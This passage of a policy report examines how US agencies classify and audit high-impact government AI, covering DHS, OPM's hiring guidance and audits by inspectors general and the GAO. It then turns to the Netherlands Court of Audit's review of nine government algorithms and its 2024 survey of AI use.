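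DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, so it's unclear whether the two retirements were related to the safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened between April and July with the systems that previously had no safeguard information. Under the memorandum, DHS should have stopped using any that did not comply.

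The deletions also leave auditors less to check. The old entry for the travellers' tool listed the steps the agency said it had taken, and an auditor could have asked for evidence of each one.

In October, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The same month, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

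### How "principal basis" takes a system out of the rules

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of them as risky in 2024. In 2025 they labelled 175 of these (85%) high-impact and downgraded the other 32. They also labelled eight other uses high-impact for the first time. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

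FedScoop counted 110 uses in the whole 2025 inventory that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then ruled were not. These include new systems as well as downgraded ones. DHS had 46 of them in its January inventory, nearly as many as the 51 it labelled high-impact.

The Biden administration's definition of rights-impacting AI, as quoted by Just Security, already used the phrase "principal basis." But Brookings describes the 2024 inventory as flagging uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is an easier test to meet. The current definition refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

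The housing applicant's case shows why agencies and critics can read OMB's definition differently. The official refused his claim because of undeclared income, so the agency could argue in good faith that the refusal was based on his bank statements, not his score of 71. But the official asked for the statements only because of the score. Someone with the same undeclared income and a score of 40 would have been paid. The AI was therefore a principal basis for choosing whom to investigate, even if it wasn't one for the refusal. OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and its list of presumed high-impact uses includes fraud detection, so there are good grounds for counting the investigation as high-impact, but the agency makes that judgment about its own system.

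HHS made a similar argument about a Palantir tool that extracts data on the parents of children separated from them at the border. HHS had classed the tool as safety-impacting in 2024, but a year later it ruled that the tool was not high-impact, on the grounds that it was narrowly focused on extracting data from scanned notices. That may be right if staff check the results. Anex-Ries complained to FedScoop that the published justifications were only two sentences long, which is too short for an outsider to tell whether the ruling was right.

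The dispute over ELITE, another Palantir tool, is about what it does. DHS ruled that it was not high-impact because it only produces standardised address data. According to internal ICE materials reviewed by the news site 404 Media, ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile dossiers on them and score how likely an address is to be current. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) adds that later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to find areas with many possible targets. If so, the tool influences where officers go, and DHS's description omits its most important function. Nobody has published the records that would settle the question, such as logs of what officers looked up before an operation.

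### The hiring memo

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the same reasoning to recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies that four uses of AI are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer and analysing completed hiring. Helping officials evaluate applicants includes résumé screening, even though OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening.

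OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. On this view, even software that scores and ranks candidates is typically not high-impact, as long as an official can trace each score to the approved scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

OPM tells agencies to treat a use of AI as high-impact if officials approve the output without looking at the underlying record, whatever the formal procedure is. OPM's guidance is not binding, and OMB's memorandum takes precedence where the two conflict.

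In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the administration's reasons. He says agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An HR employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while others benefit from faster hiring. Hiring now takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr argues that the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome of a minimum-qualifications check, and that AI highlighting the relevant lines only helps the official find them.

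Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to their treatment of applicant evaluation. A tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job without triggering any of the safeguards, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested to FedScoop asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be easier to answer, but it would bring in many minor tools, an outcome the administration wants to avoid.

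OPM's written conditions are strict, and meeting them takes staff time. If officials still read every application in full, AI saves time only by helping them find the relevant passages faster. Agencies save much more time if officials leave some applications unread, but that use is high-impact under OPM's test. Some agencies may not have the staff for careful review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who said in October that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He was talking mainly about AI agents on government networks, but hiring offices that have lost staff could face the same problem.

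An auditor could check whether the human review is real by examining document logs like those in the housing example and by comparing officials' recorded reasons for rejecting applicants with the AI's. OPM requires hiring records to remain auditable and plans to cover AI-assisted steps in its oversight of agencies' hiring, but it has not ordered an audit of this kind. Inspectors general can still challenge agencies' classifications. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general disputed the agency's view that a loan-fraud pilot was not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

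## United States: what inspectors general and the GAO have examined

Inspectors general and the GAO can examine an agency's AI without being invited, and since the start of 2025 they have done so at several large agencies. They have mostly checked policies, inventories and paperwork. None of the AI audits described here sampled decisions that a model had influenced and counted how many were wrong. These audits are only a selection, which doesn't include the Justice Department inspector general's audit of AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, described in Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*.

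### How auditors choose a topic

By law, inspectors general must arrange an audit of their agency's financial statements and evaluate its information security every year. Neither duty requires them to test AI-assisted decisions, and both take priority when they assign staff.

Congress requests other audits, and most of the GAO's work starts with a request or a legal mandate. Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez requested the audit of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that became GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026. Lawmakers can also ask inspectors general to investigate. The Homeland Security inspector general began examining, at lawmakers' request, whether biometric screening at airports improves security while protecting passengers' privacy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal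 policy shifts*.

Hotline tips usually lead to investigations rather than audits. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more effective federal government, distinguishes audits, which examine a programme, from investigations, which follow up tips and referrals about a person suspected of misconduct. The man who lost his housing benefit has nobody to accuse of fraud, and he may not know that software scored him. A run of similar complaints could still lead an office to audit the programme.

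The rest comes from the office's own annual plan. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, groups its planned projects by theme. For fiscal year 2026, TIGTA (2025) put managing a reduced workforce and budget first, followed by operational efficiency, protecting taxpayer data and changes in tax law. An office includes an AI system in its plan if it thinks the system matters more than the other things it could examine that year.

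Once an audit starts, the auditors have strong powers. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets an inspector general see the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, which would include a software supplier. The heads of a few departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, can stop an audit that would disclose certain sensitive information, but Congress gets notice. The GAO also has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them. Inspectors general and the GAO can recommend changes but can't order them, and the agency responds in writing.

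In the audits below, the trouble was more often that the records did not exist.

### Incomplete inventories

The GAO found 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from the ten the agency had reported in August 2022. The public could learn about fewer than half of them, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The GAO's auditors could see all 126, but over a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency, and several AI tools that the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases were missing.

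Some of the growth came from listing older uses late. According to the GAO, 43 uses had started before the first inventory in August 2022 but did not appear in the internal one until 2023 or later. A system that looks for possible insider threats among people with access to IRS systems was under way in November 2022 but was not added to the inventory until June 2025. Officials said that the rules on what to include kept changing and that it took time to tell everyone. The IRS agreed to all eight recommendations. By then its research and analytics office had lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, the people an auditor would need to ask how a model works.

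The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a longer gap, publishing no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, which also reported the gap. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, dated 4 May 2026, covers this finding only briefly. Members of Congress requested the report, which is mainly about how AI might help small firms win government contracts.

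The SBA had used machine learning since at least 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The agency has since discontinued the tool, so a business it flagged could never have found it in a public inventory while it was running. Officials told the GAO that by March 2025 the agency had dropped, paused or never deployed all 21 AI uses on an internal list from 2024. They said the pause gave them time to check the uses against new executive orders. In May, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year, FedScoop reported.

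### Missing assessments and test records

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, which the Agriculture Department's office of inspector general (OIG) issued on 12 May 2026, covers all 82 AI uses that the department's inventory listed as in operation. Of these, 73 had gone live without an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision that a system's security risks are acceptable. The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relies on system owners to report their systems once a year.

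The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on people's rights, benefits or safety, and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether each was high-impact. The department had not carried out or documented those reviews as required. The inspectors chose the eight by judgement, not at random, so the result does not give a rate for all 82. But these were the uses that most needed a review, and without one the department can't know which systems the minimum safeguards apply to. The department promised a department-wide rule on impact assessments by 30 September 2026. The inspection did not examine whether any of the 82 had treated a farmer or a food-stamp recipient wrongly.

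TIGTA found a similar gap at the IRS in September 2026. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reported that the auditors looked at how the agency had checked the data behind five AI uses. One had documents describing numerous test procedures, and the other four had no testing documents. IRS managers said they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to document or standardise them. They may well have done them, but without records an auditor can't confirm it and the agency's next data scientist can't repeat the checks. The IRS also committed to completing impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI as of November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

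The Homeland Security audit, released in January 2025, predates the current rules. The inspector general examined whether the department had developed AI policies and put them into effect, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The auditors credited the department for issuing guidance, appointing a chief AI officer and setting up a task force, but considered these steps insufficient and made 20 recommendations. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that gaps remained in ensuring responsible use of AI, including in biometrics.

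### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs gives clinical staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. A doctor might paste in a transcript of a visit and ask for a draft of the medical record. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published on 11 June 2026, examines this practice.

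Nobody could tell the reviewers how much staff used the chatbots for patient care, so the reviewers looked at an internal app where employees share their prompts, the instructions they give the software. They classed 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for other purposes. They also interviewed officials and read policies and messages.

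They did not run the prompts or check the output. The error rates they cite come from an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation, which found a 1.5% rate of invented content and a 3.5% rate of missing relevant content. Its researchers rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they might affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Those rates may not hold for the department's chatbots or for prompts employees wrote themselves. The office could have run the 79 clinical prompts on fictitious visits and asked doctors to count the mistakes. This would have tested the chatbots, but not the records that staff went on to sign.

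Testing the signed records would have been much harder because the department does not mark which ones AI helped to write. The reviewers searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI. An employee reporting a wrong dose would have filed it under medication, perhaps without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note.

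The two chatbots were not among the 90 uses for which the department reported safeguards in April, because it had never labelled them high-impact. It did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a trial tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Most of the shared clinical prompts do much the same job. Officials compared the chatbots to a search engine, but the reviewers rejected this because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text. An official also told the reviewers that the aim was to minimise bureaucratic oversight, which VA OIG acknowledged was consistent with OMB's memorandum.

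The review led to changes before it was finished. The office warned of a patient safety risk in January 2026, and the department then gave its patient safety centre a place on an AI committee and planned an AI category for incident reports. Rules on which clinical uses are acceptable are due by April 2027. A review of this kind can fix a gap in monitoring without anyone measuring how many mistakes went unnoticed because of it. The reviewers had used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts, and said they checked its output against the originals.

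### The models that select tax returns

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025) came closer to testing results. An examination, the IRS's term for its inspection of a taxpayer's return, gives auditors such as TIGTA a later answer to compare with the model's prediction, which most AI-assisted decisions lack. A model flags a return as suspicious, an examiner reviews it, and the tax bill either changes or stays the same. The share of examinations that leave the bill the same, called the no-change rate, roughly measures how often the IRS examines people needlessly, though an examiner can also miss a real error.

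The older method for individuals, in use since 1969, scores returns using the results of past examinations. The newer models estimate what each line of a return should be from the other figures on it, and the further the taxpayer's own figure is from the estimate, the higher the risk score. Because these models find unusual returns, an honest taxpayer who had an unusual year could also score highly. The audit covered four such models, and the table gives their status when TIGTA reported.

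| Model | What it does | Status | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual classification | Suggests the three issues most worth examining on a return already selected | In use | Controlled trial against manual sorting before launch |
| Individual selection | Scores returns to decide which to examine | Pilot | More tax assessed per hour, but a higher no-change rate |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Scores returns of companies with $10 million to $250 million in assets | In use since March 2021 | No specific data on the examinations it led to |
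| Large Partnership Compliance | Looks for risk in the largest partnerships' returns | In use | 82 returns under examination, none finished |

In the pilot, the selection model did well at collecting more tax for each hour of work, but it did worse than the existing method at leaving compliant people alone. Whether it counts as an improvement therefore depends on which measure is used. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

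TIGTA set out to determine how effective the models were. Its auditors interviewed managers, read the pilot results, collected the costs and confirmed that the 82 partnerships were under examination. They said they limited their analysis to the no-change rate by type of return, such as individual or corporate. They did not compare the results for returns picked by a model with those for returns picked another way. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and improve its models, but did not itself use those results to test them, though the report's title is easy to misread on this point. By the definitions used here, this was a governance audit with some figures on performance.

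An outcome audit looks feasible for the first model in the table, because examiners record each adjustment by issue and amount when they close a case. TIGTA listed comparisons the IRS could make: how often the suggested issues led to an adjustment, which issues added by examiners proved productive, and where the software and the examiner disagreed. An auditor with the same data could make the same comparisons.

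The corporate model is harder, because nobody had tied examination results to it. There is at least a benchmark, since an earlier TIGTA audit found that nearly 50% of the examinations chosen by the model it replaced had ended with no change. Suppose that the new model had cut this to 40%. By the same formula as in the housing example, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level, an auditor would need

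*n* = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 384

finished examinations for each model. The 82 partnership cases are too few for such a test. Even when all of them are complete, a no-change rate of 50% would have a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, and large partnership examinations can take several years. The IRS had also rejected a GAO recommendation from 2023 to create new codes that would track the resources and results of these examinations.

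An outcome audit would also have to cover returns that the models did not select. The IRS told TIGTA that it was already reviewing a sample of partnership returns in which the model had found no risk. It also runs the National Research Program, whose examinations provide statistically valid data on how well taxpayers comply. An independent auditor could use both sources, and would need them to determine whether the models burden some groups of honest taxpayers more than others, which TIGTA did not test.

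Outsiders can't build much on this work using the published text, because TIGTA redacted the data used to train the corporate model and the results of its tests on past examinations, presumably to keep anyone from learning how to avoid selection.

The IRS agreed with all three recommendations, but said that acting on two of them, on using examination results and on a measurement plan, would depend on staffing and expected Treasury guidance. Performance data were still a problem a year later in a different part of the agency. In July 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reported TIGTA's finding that the IRS's chatbot data were too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked.

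### Governance audits and the tests they left out

The table sorts the seven main audits and lists a test of outcomes for each one that the auditors could have added or that someone could still do.

| Audit | Type | A possible outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's AI policies (January 2025) | Governance | Check a sample of people whom one system flagged |
| IRS return selection models (May 2025) | Governance, with some performance figures | Compare examinations chosen by each model with those chosen by older methods |
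| IRS inventory and staffing (March 2026) | Governance | Review cases built with the tools missing from the inventory |
| SBA inventory (May 2026) | Governance | Reopen loan files that the discontinued fraud tool had flagged |
| Agriculture's AI controls (May 2026) | Governance | Sample decisions from the eight uses that the inspectors picked |
| Veterans Affairs chatbots (June 2026) | Governance | Compare AI-drafted notes with recordings of the visits |
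| IRS data checks (September 2026) | Governance | Repeat the checks on the four uses without documents |

The table leaves out an audit at the Department of Health and Human Services, announced in July 2026.

One other TIGTA report came closer to examining outcomes, but it concerned ordinary data matching. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had sent the IRS names and addresses to compare with tax records. According to AP's *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*, TIGTA found that inconsistent formatting and the IRS's matching criteria had led to errors. A wrong match could send officers to the wrong address, so the next step would be to trace what officers did with the results.

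Auditors have practical reasons for doing so many governance audits. OMB's memorandum gives them a list of documents to request, and they can quickly establish that one is missing. Testing outcomes takes far more time and expertise. It also makes some sense to look at governance first. If the Agriculture Department can't identify which of its systems are high-impact, an auditor doesn't know where to begin sampling.

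### Fewer staff and fewer reports

The offices that would audit these decisions have shrunk. In 2025, President Trump fired inspectors general across the government, including 11 of the 13 in Cabinet departments, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The White House cited changing priorities.

That October, OMB also withheld funding from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which sets professional standards for inspector general offices and runs Oversight.gov, which collects their reports. The site went offline for a time. An OMB spokesman said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan and that the public should not have to pay for it. OMB released money for the council after Republican senators objected.

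By 31 May 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The administration's 2027 budget proposal had projected a reduction of about that size, but not until the end of that fiscal year. The administration says it wants a more efficient and accountable government, and it has cut staff in most agencies, not only in the watchdogs. Congress has, on average, declined to cut the offices' funding since fiscal year 2024, despite repeated requests.

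The offices also issued fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026). On average, audit reports fell by 15% and investigative reports by 25% compared with a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audit reports, while the offices at two departments issued more than before.

The Partnership attributes much of the decline to the firings and staff cuts. This is plausible, particularly for investigations, because the three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development) also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. But the same half-year included a 43-day government shutdown, nearly a quarter of the period. The shutdown stopped the Veterans Affairs team's work on its chatbot review from 20 October to 12 November. Some of the missing reports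 may just be late. Each report also counts equally in the figures, whether it reviews one clinic or audits a whole department, although the Partnership sees little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious audits.

The figures are even less informative about audits of AI, because they don't separate those from other audits. They cover the main inspector general of each Cabinet department, and those offices did only three of the seven audits in the table. The GAO, which is part of Congress, did two. TIGTA did the other two, and it is separate from the Treasury Department's main inspector general, so the 31% staff cut reported for Treasury may not apply to it. Five of the seven audits were published in 2026, after most of the cuts, but a selection like this can't show a trend.

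Staff cuts may reduce AI audits more than other audits. An office that loses a fifth of its staff must still complete the financial and security work that the law requires, so it has to cut optional work, which includes most AI audits. Outcome audits would be especially likely to be cut. But Congress can ask for more of these audits, and an inspector general who considers AI a serious risk can put it at the top of next year's plan.

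## The Netherlands: nine algorithms examined by the national audit office

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms used by central government and related public bodies. Six did not meet its basic requirements. Unlike most of the American auditors, the Dutch auditors examined each system separately and saw the models. But they tested how well the agencies controlled their algorithms and did not check whether the decisions were right.

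### A framework of 63 questions

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) started in 2020 by asking ministries for their most important algorithms that predict something or prescribe an action. The ministries reported 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its algorithms, according to the office's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The office defines an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer follows automatically, which includes simple rule-based systems.

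The auditors found no comprehensive, practical tool for assessing algorithms, so they wrote one. They drew on EU data protection law, the scientific literature and existing standards for IT security and management. The framework has 63 questions in four groups:

- governance and accountability (8 questions), such as who is responsible and what the agency has agreed with its suppliers
- model and data (24), such as how the agency tests the model and whether the data are representative
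- privacy (15)
- IT general controls (16), which include who can open or change the system, logs and backups

For the fifth perspective, ethics, the office linked principles such as fairness to questions in the other four groups rather than writing separate questions.

Each question is linked to a risk. One risk is that a model systematically disadvantages particular people or groups, so the auditors ask whether the organisation ensures that its choices about the model create no bias. Another is that the algorithm does not work as designed, so they ask which checks the organisation has used to reconcile its input with its output and make sure the processing is accurate and complete. If 10,000 applications go into a benefits system, for example, 10,000 results should come out. In 2022 the auditors found that agencies often skipped this comparison and assumed that everything had worked if there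 were no error messages.

The office first tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommends extra checks on people's applications, a system that detects unusual objects, and facial recognition for entry to a building. Two of the three owners could not prove that they had the IT risks under control. The office reported its findings in general terms and gave no verdict on any individual algorithm.

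### How the auditors chose the nine

The audit office decides for itself what to investigate, so it did not need an invitation from any agency. For the 2022 audit, the auditors added to their earlier list of algorithms from sources such as press reports, the national ombudsman and colleagues who audit the ministries every year. They then looked for algorithms that greatly affected people or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. They also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques. The full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), warns that such a selection does not support conclusions about the whole government.

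The algorithms also had to be in use, which excluded a model that the benefits department had run from April 2013 to July 2020. The model selected the applications with the highest risk of errors for staff to check by hand, much like the software that scored the invented housing applicant. The Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. With that model excluded, the auditors examined only the rules that calculate who is entitled to housing benefit and how much they receive. The nine algorithms also did not include the profiling system for student grants, which outsiders later examined.

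| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Adds the vehicle owner's name and address to traffic fines | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Compares files and sends municipalities signals about people on welfare | Passed |
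| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' applications for COVID-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department | Decides on housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Decides on state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |
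| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the proportions of passport photos | Failed on several counts |

The auditors classed seven of the nine algorithms as technically simple. The other two, used for passport photos and crime forecasts, were complex, but neither made decisions on its own.

### What counted as a failure

The auditors asked each organisation to explain, with supporting documents, how it limited each risk in the framework. They also interviewed staff and noted what they saw during the interviews. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. The organisations could respond to the ratings and send more evidence before the auditors finalised them.

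An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of twelve key elements. The Enterprise Agency, the benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank could not adequately show that only the necessary staff could see the data or change the algorithm. This is a serious weakness, since one unauthorised change could affect thousands of decisions, but the auditors did not report that anyone had made such a change. When asked later, the government said it knew of no incidents caused by poor IT management of algorithms.

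The other three had wider problems. The police had not checked their crime forecasts for bias or carried out a privacy assessment. They had also collected data on nationality that they did not use in the calculations. The migration directorate and the identity office had contracted out their algorithms without adequate agreements with the supplier.

### A failed algorithm: passport photos

When someone applies for a passport, a municipal official looks at the photo, and the software then checks whether the eyes are level and whether the head is centred, complete and the right size. Officials used to check this with a ruler. The official makes the final decision and can overrule the software.

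The National Office for Identity Data had left a supplier to develop and maintain this software. Their contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether it still worked as intended. The office did not know which variables the algorithm used. The auditors therefore could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others.

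The office replied that it had since carried out the missing privacy assessment and that the supplier could no longer change the algorithm without its knowledge. It had received no complaints from the public or from the authorities that issue passports. But someone whose photo is rejected will probably have another taken without suspecting the software.

Counting wrongful rejections from past records would be difficult. The government told parliament in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2022) that linked systems keep the photo for 16 years, along with the official's reason for overruling the software. The Algorithm Register's *Checking proportions of passport photo for a travel document*, last changed in June 2024, states that the algorithm's result appears on the screen but nobody records it. If an official accepts a photo the software rejected, the system stores only a general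 label, because the full reason might be medical or religious.

An auditor could get around this by running a new set of photos through the software and measuring each one by hand. By the formula in the housing example, about 430 suitable photos from each of two groups would be enough to detect a difference between wrongful rejection rates of 5% and 10%. Skin tone would be sensible to test because the software relies partly on contrast between pixels. According to the register, the supplier trained the software on people of varied demographics and there are no known problems, but the entry gives no error rates.

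### A passed algorithm: fitness to drive

The Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing uses a decision tree based on the legal medical requirements for drivers. Doctors send in measurable results from their examinations, and the software combines these with the driver's health declaration. It can declare the driver fit, refer them for further examination or make a proposal to a member of staff. A human always reviews the case before the office refuses a driver.

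This algorithm passed because the office had adequate measures for every key element that applied. It controlled access, changes and backups, and its public privacy policy explained how particular algorithms use people's data. Applicants could object to a decision.

The office also checks samples of the algorithm's decisions from time to time. The government told parliament that these checks had revealed no shortcomings, but did not give the sample sizes. Size matters because a sample of 60 decisions without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below about 5%. An outside auditor would need to include approvals and referrals because staff already review every refusal, so the mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are clearing someone who is unfit to drive and sending a healthy person for an unnecessary examination.

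### Controls that work and decisions that may not

This was an unusually detailed governance audit, but an algorithm could pass it without anyone knowing how often it was right.

One example is the Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm. It compares welfare recipients' records with other files and alerts the municipality if, for example, someone seems to receive welfare from two municipalities at once. The algorithm passed the audit. Five months later, the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up the alerts or whether they were correct.

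The Enterprise Agency's risk model failed the audit, but not because of its decisions. The agency pointed out that the auditors had rated its controls on model and data as fully effective. But the auditors also found that nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it was unclear whether the agency was right to grant or reject those applications. The scheme received 722,000 applications, worth over €8 billion in support. An auditor could have recalculated a random sample of 300 automatic approvals using the businesses' tax records.

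The auditors recommended that agencies check for bias by comparing outcomes between groups of people, but they did not make the comparisons themselves. The police system might have been the easiest to test. The police had already published the system's variables and an outline of its code after a freedom of information request, and its forecasts for each area could be compared with the crimes people later reported. The justice inspectorate read the code in 2021 and found it clear, but did not assess the problems the auditors later raised.

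### Whether the six were fixed

All six algorithms stayed in use. The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether this was responsible, and was satisfied with their answers. The decision to continue therefore rested on self-assessments. Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the interior ministry's letter to the auditors, includes the replies:

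- The identity office and the Enterprise Agency fixed some of the problems and promised or added further measures.
- The benefits department argued that its general IT controls also covered the algorithm, and formally accepted the remaining risk.
- The Social Insurance Bank said that the framework was mainly for self-learning systems, while its own algorithm followed simple rules.
- The migration directorate considered the risks acceptable and expected its IT service to meet government security standards by the end of 2022.
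- The police said that their forecasts concerned areas and had no legal effect on individuals, and that the auditors had applied the wrong privacy law.

The police had a point, because a forecast about a neighbourhood is not a decision about a person, but it can still bring more patrols to the people who live there. The auditors had warned that if officers had watched some areas more closely in the past, the data could reproduce that pattern. The government answered that the data came mainly from crimes that the public reported. That reduces the problem, but people in some neighbourhoods may report crime more readily than people in others.

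The audit office called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and said that its requirements came from existing laws and standards. By October 2022 the police were looking for further measures on every point, and the government had promised an impact analysis of the migration algorithm. The government added that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective, and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented.

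The police stopped using the system on 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The newspaper NRC reported that they dropped it quietly, and Van Weel (2026), the justice minister, answered questions about this in parliament in March. The passport photo software was still in use when the identity office last updated its entry. It is unclear whether the remaining four would pass today.

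The office has continued to audit algorithms on a smaller scale. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), it was examining three that year as part of its annual audit of the ministries, as it had in previous years. In 2024 it also published a study of algorithms that use passenger data for border checks.

### The 2024 survey

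In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of AI in 70 government organisations, which together reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experimental and 141 had been discontinued. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that another 120 were in regular use. These figures leave five systems unaccounted for. The police had the most systems, 23, while 88% of the organisations used three or fewer.

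The organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of their systems. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, which makes this less alarming. But for 35% of the systems in use, the organisations also did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set goals for it.

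Organisations classed most of their systems as minimal risk. The audit office concluded that they have an incentive to choose a lower risk class, because high-risk systems must meet extra conditions under the EU AI Act. Canadian and American agencies have a similar incentive when they rate the risk of their own systems.

### Why nine out of 433 is not a coverage rate

The nine audited algorithms can't be treated as 2.1% of the 433 systems in the survey, because the survey counted only AI, while the audit included simple rules and file comparisons. Most of the nine probably don't belong in the 433. The survey also included experiments and discontinued systems, which the auditors had deliberately left out, and it took place two years after the audit.

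It is still possible to estimate a rough upper limit on the share of AI systems audited. The passport and police algorithms both used machine learning and were still running in 2024. If both were among the 120 AI systems in regular use, the 2022 audit covered 1.7% of them. If the office examined three more algorithms in each of the next two years, and all six were AI systems in regular use, the total would be eight out of 120, or just under 7%. At three a year, auditing all 120 once would take 40 years, though many may not need an audit.

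Audit coverage may be much higher when measured by the number of people affected, as it was in Sweden. The software that applies the housing benefit rules also handles three other benefits, and calculates €15.8 billion a year in payments to 5.7 million households, but the auditors examined only the housing benefit rules. The government told parliament in 2022 that it did not know how many algorithms made automated decisions, so nobody can calculate overall audit coverage of those decisions.

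### The register and the municipalities

Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register in 2024. By December 2025 the register listed 1,245 algorithms from 289 government organisations. That total includes discontinued systems, such as the police forecasts, and doesn't show how many systems are missing from the register.

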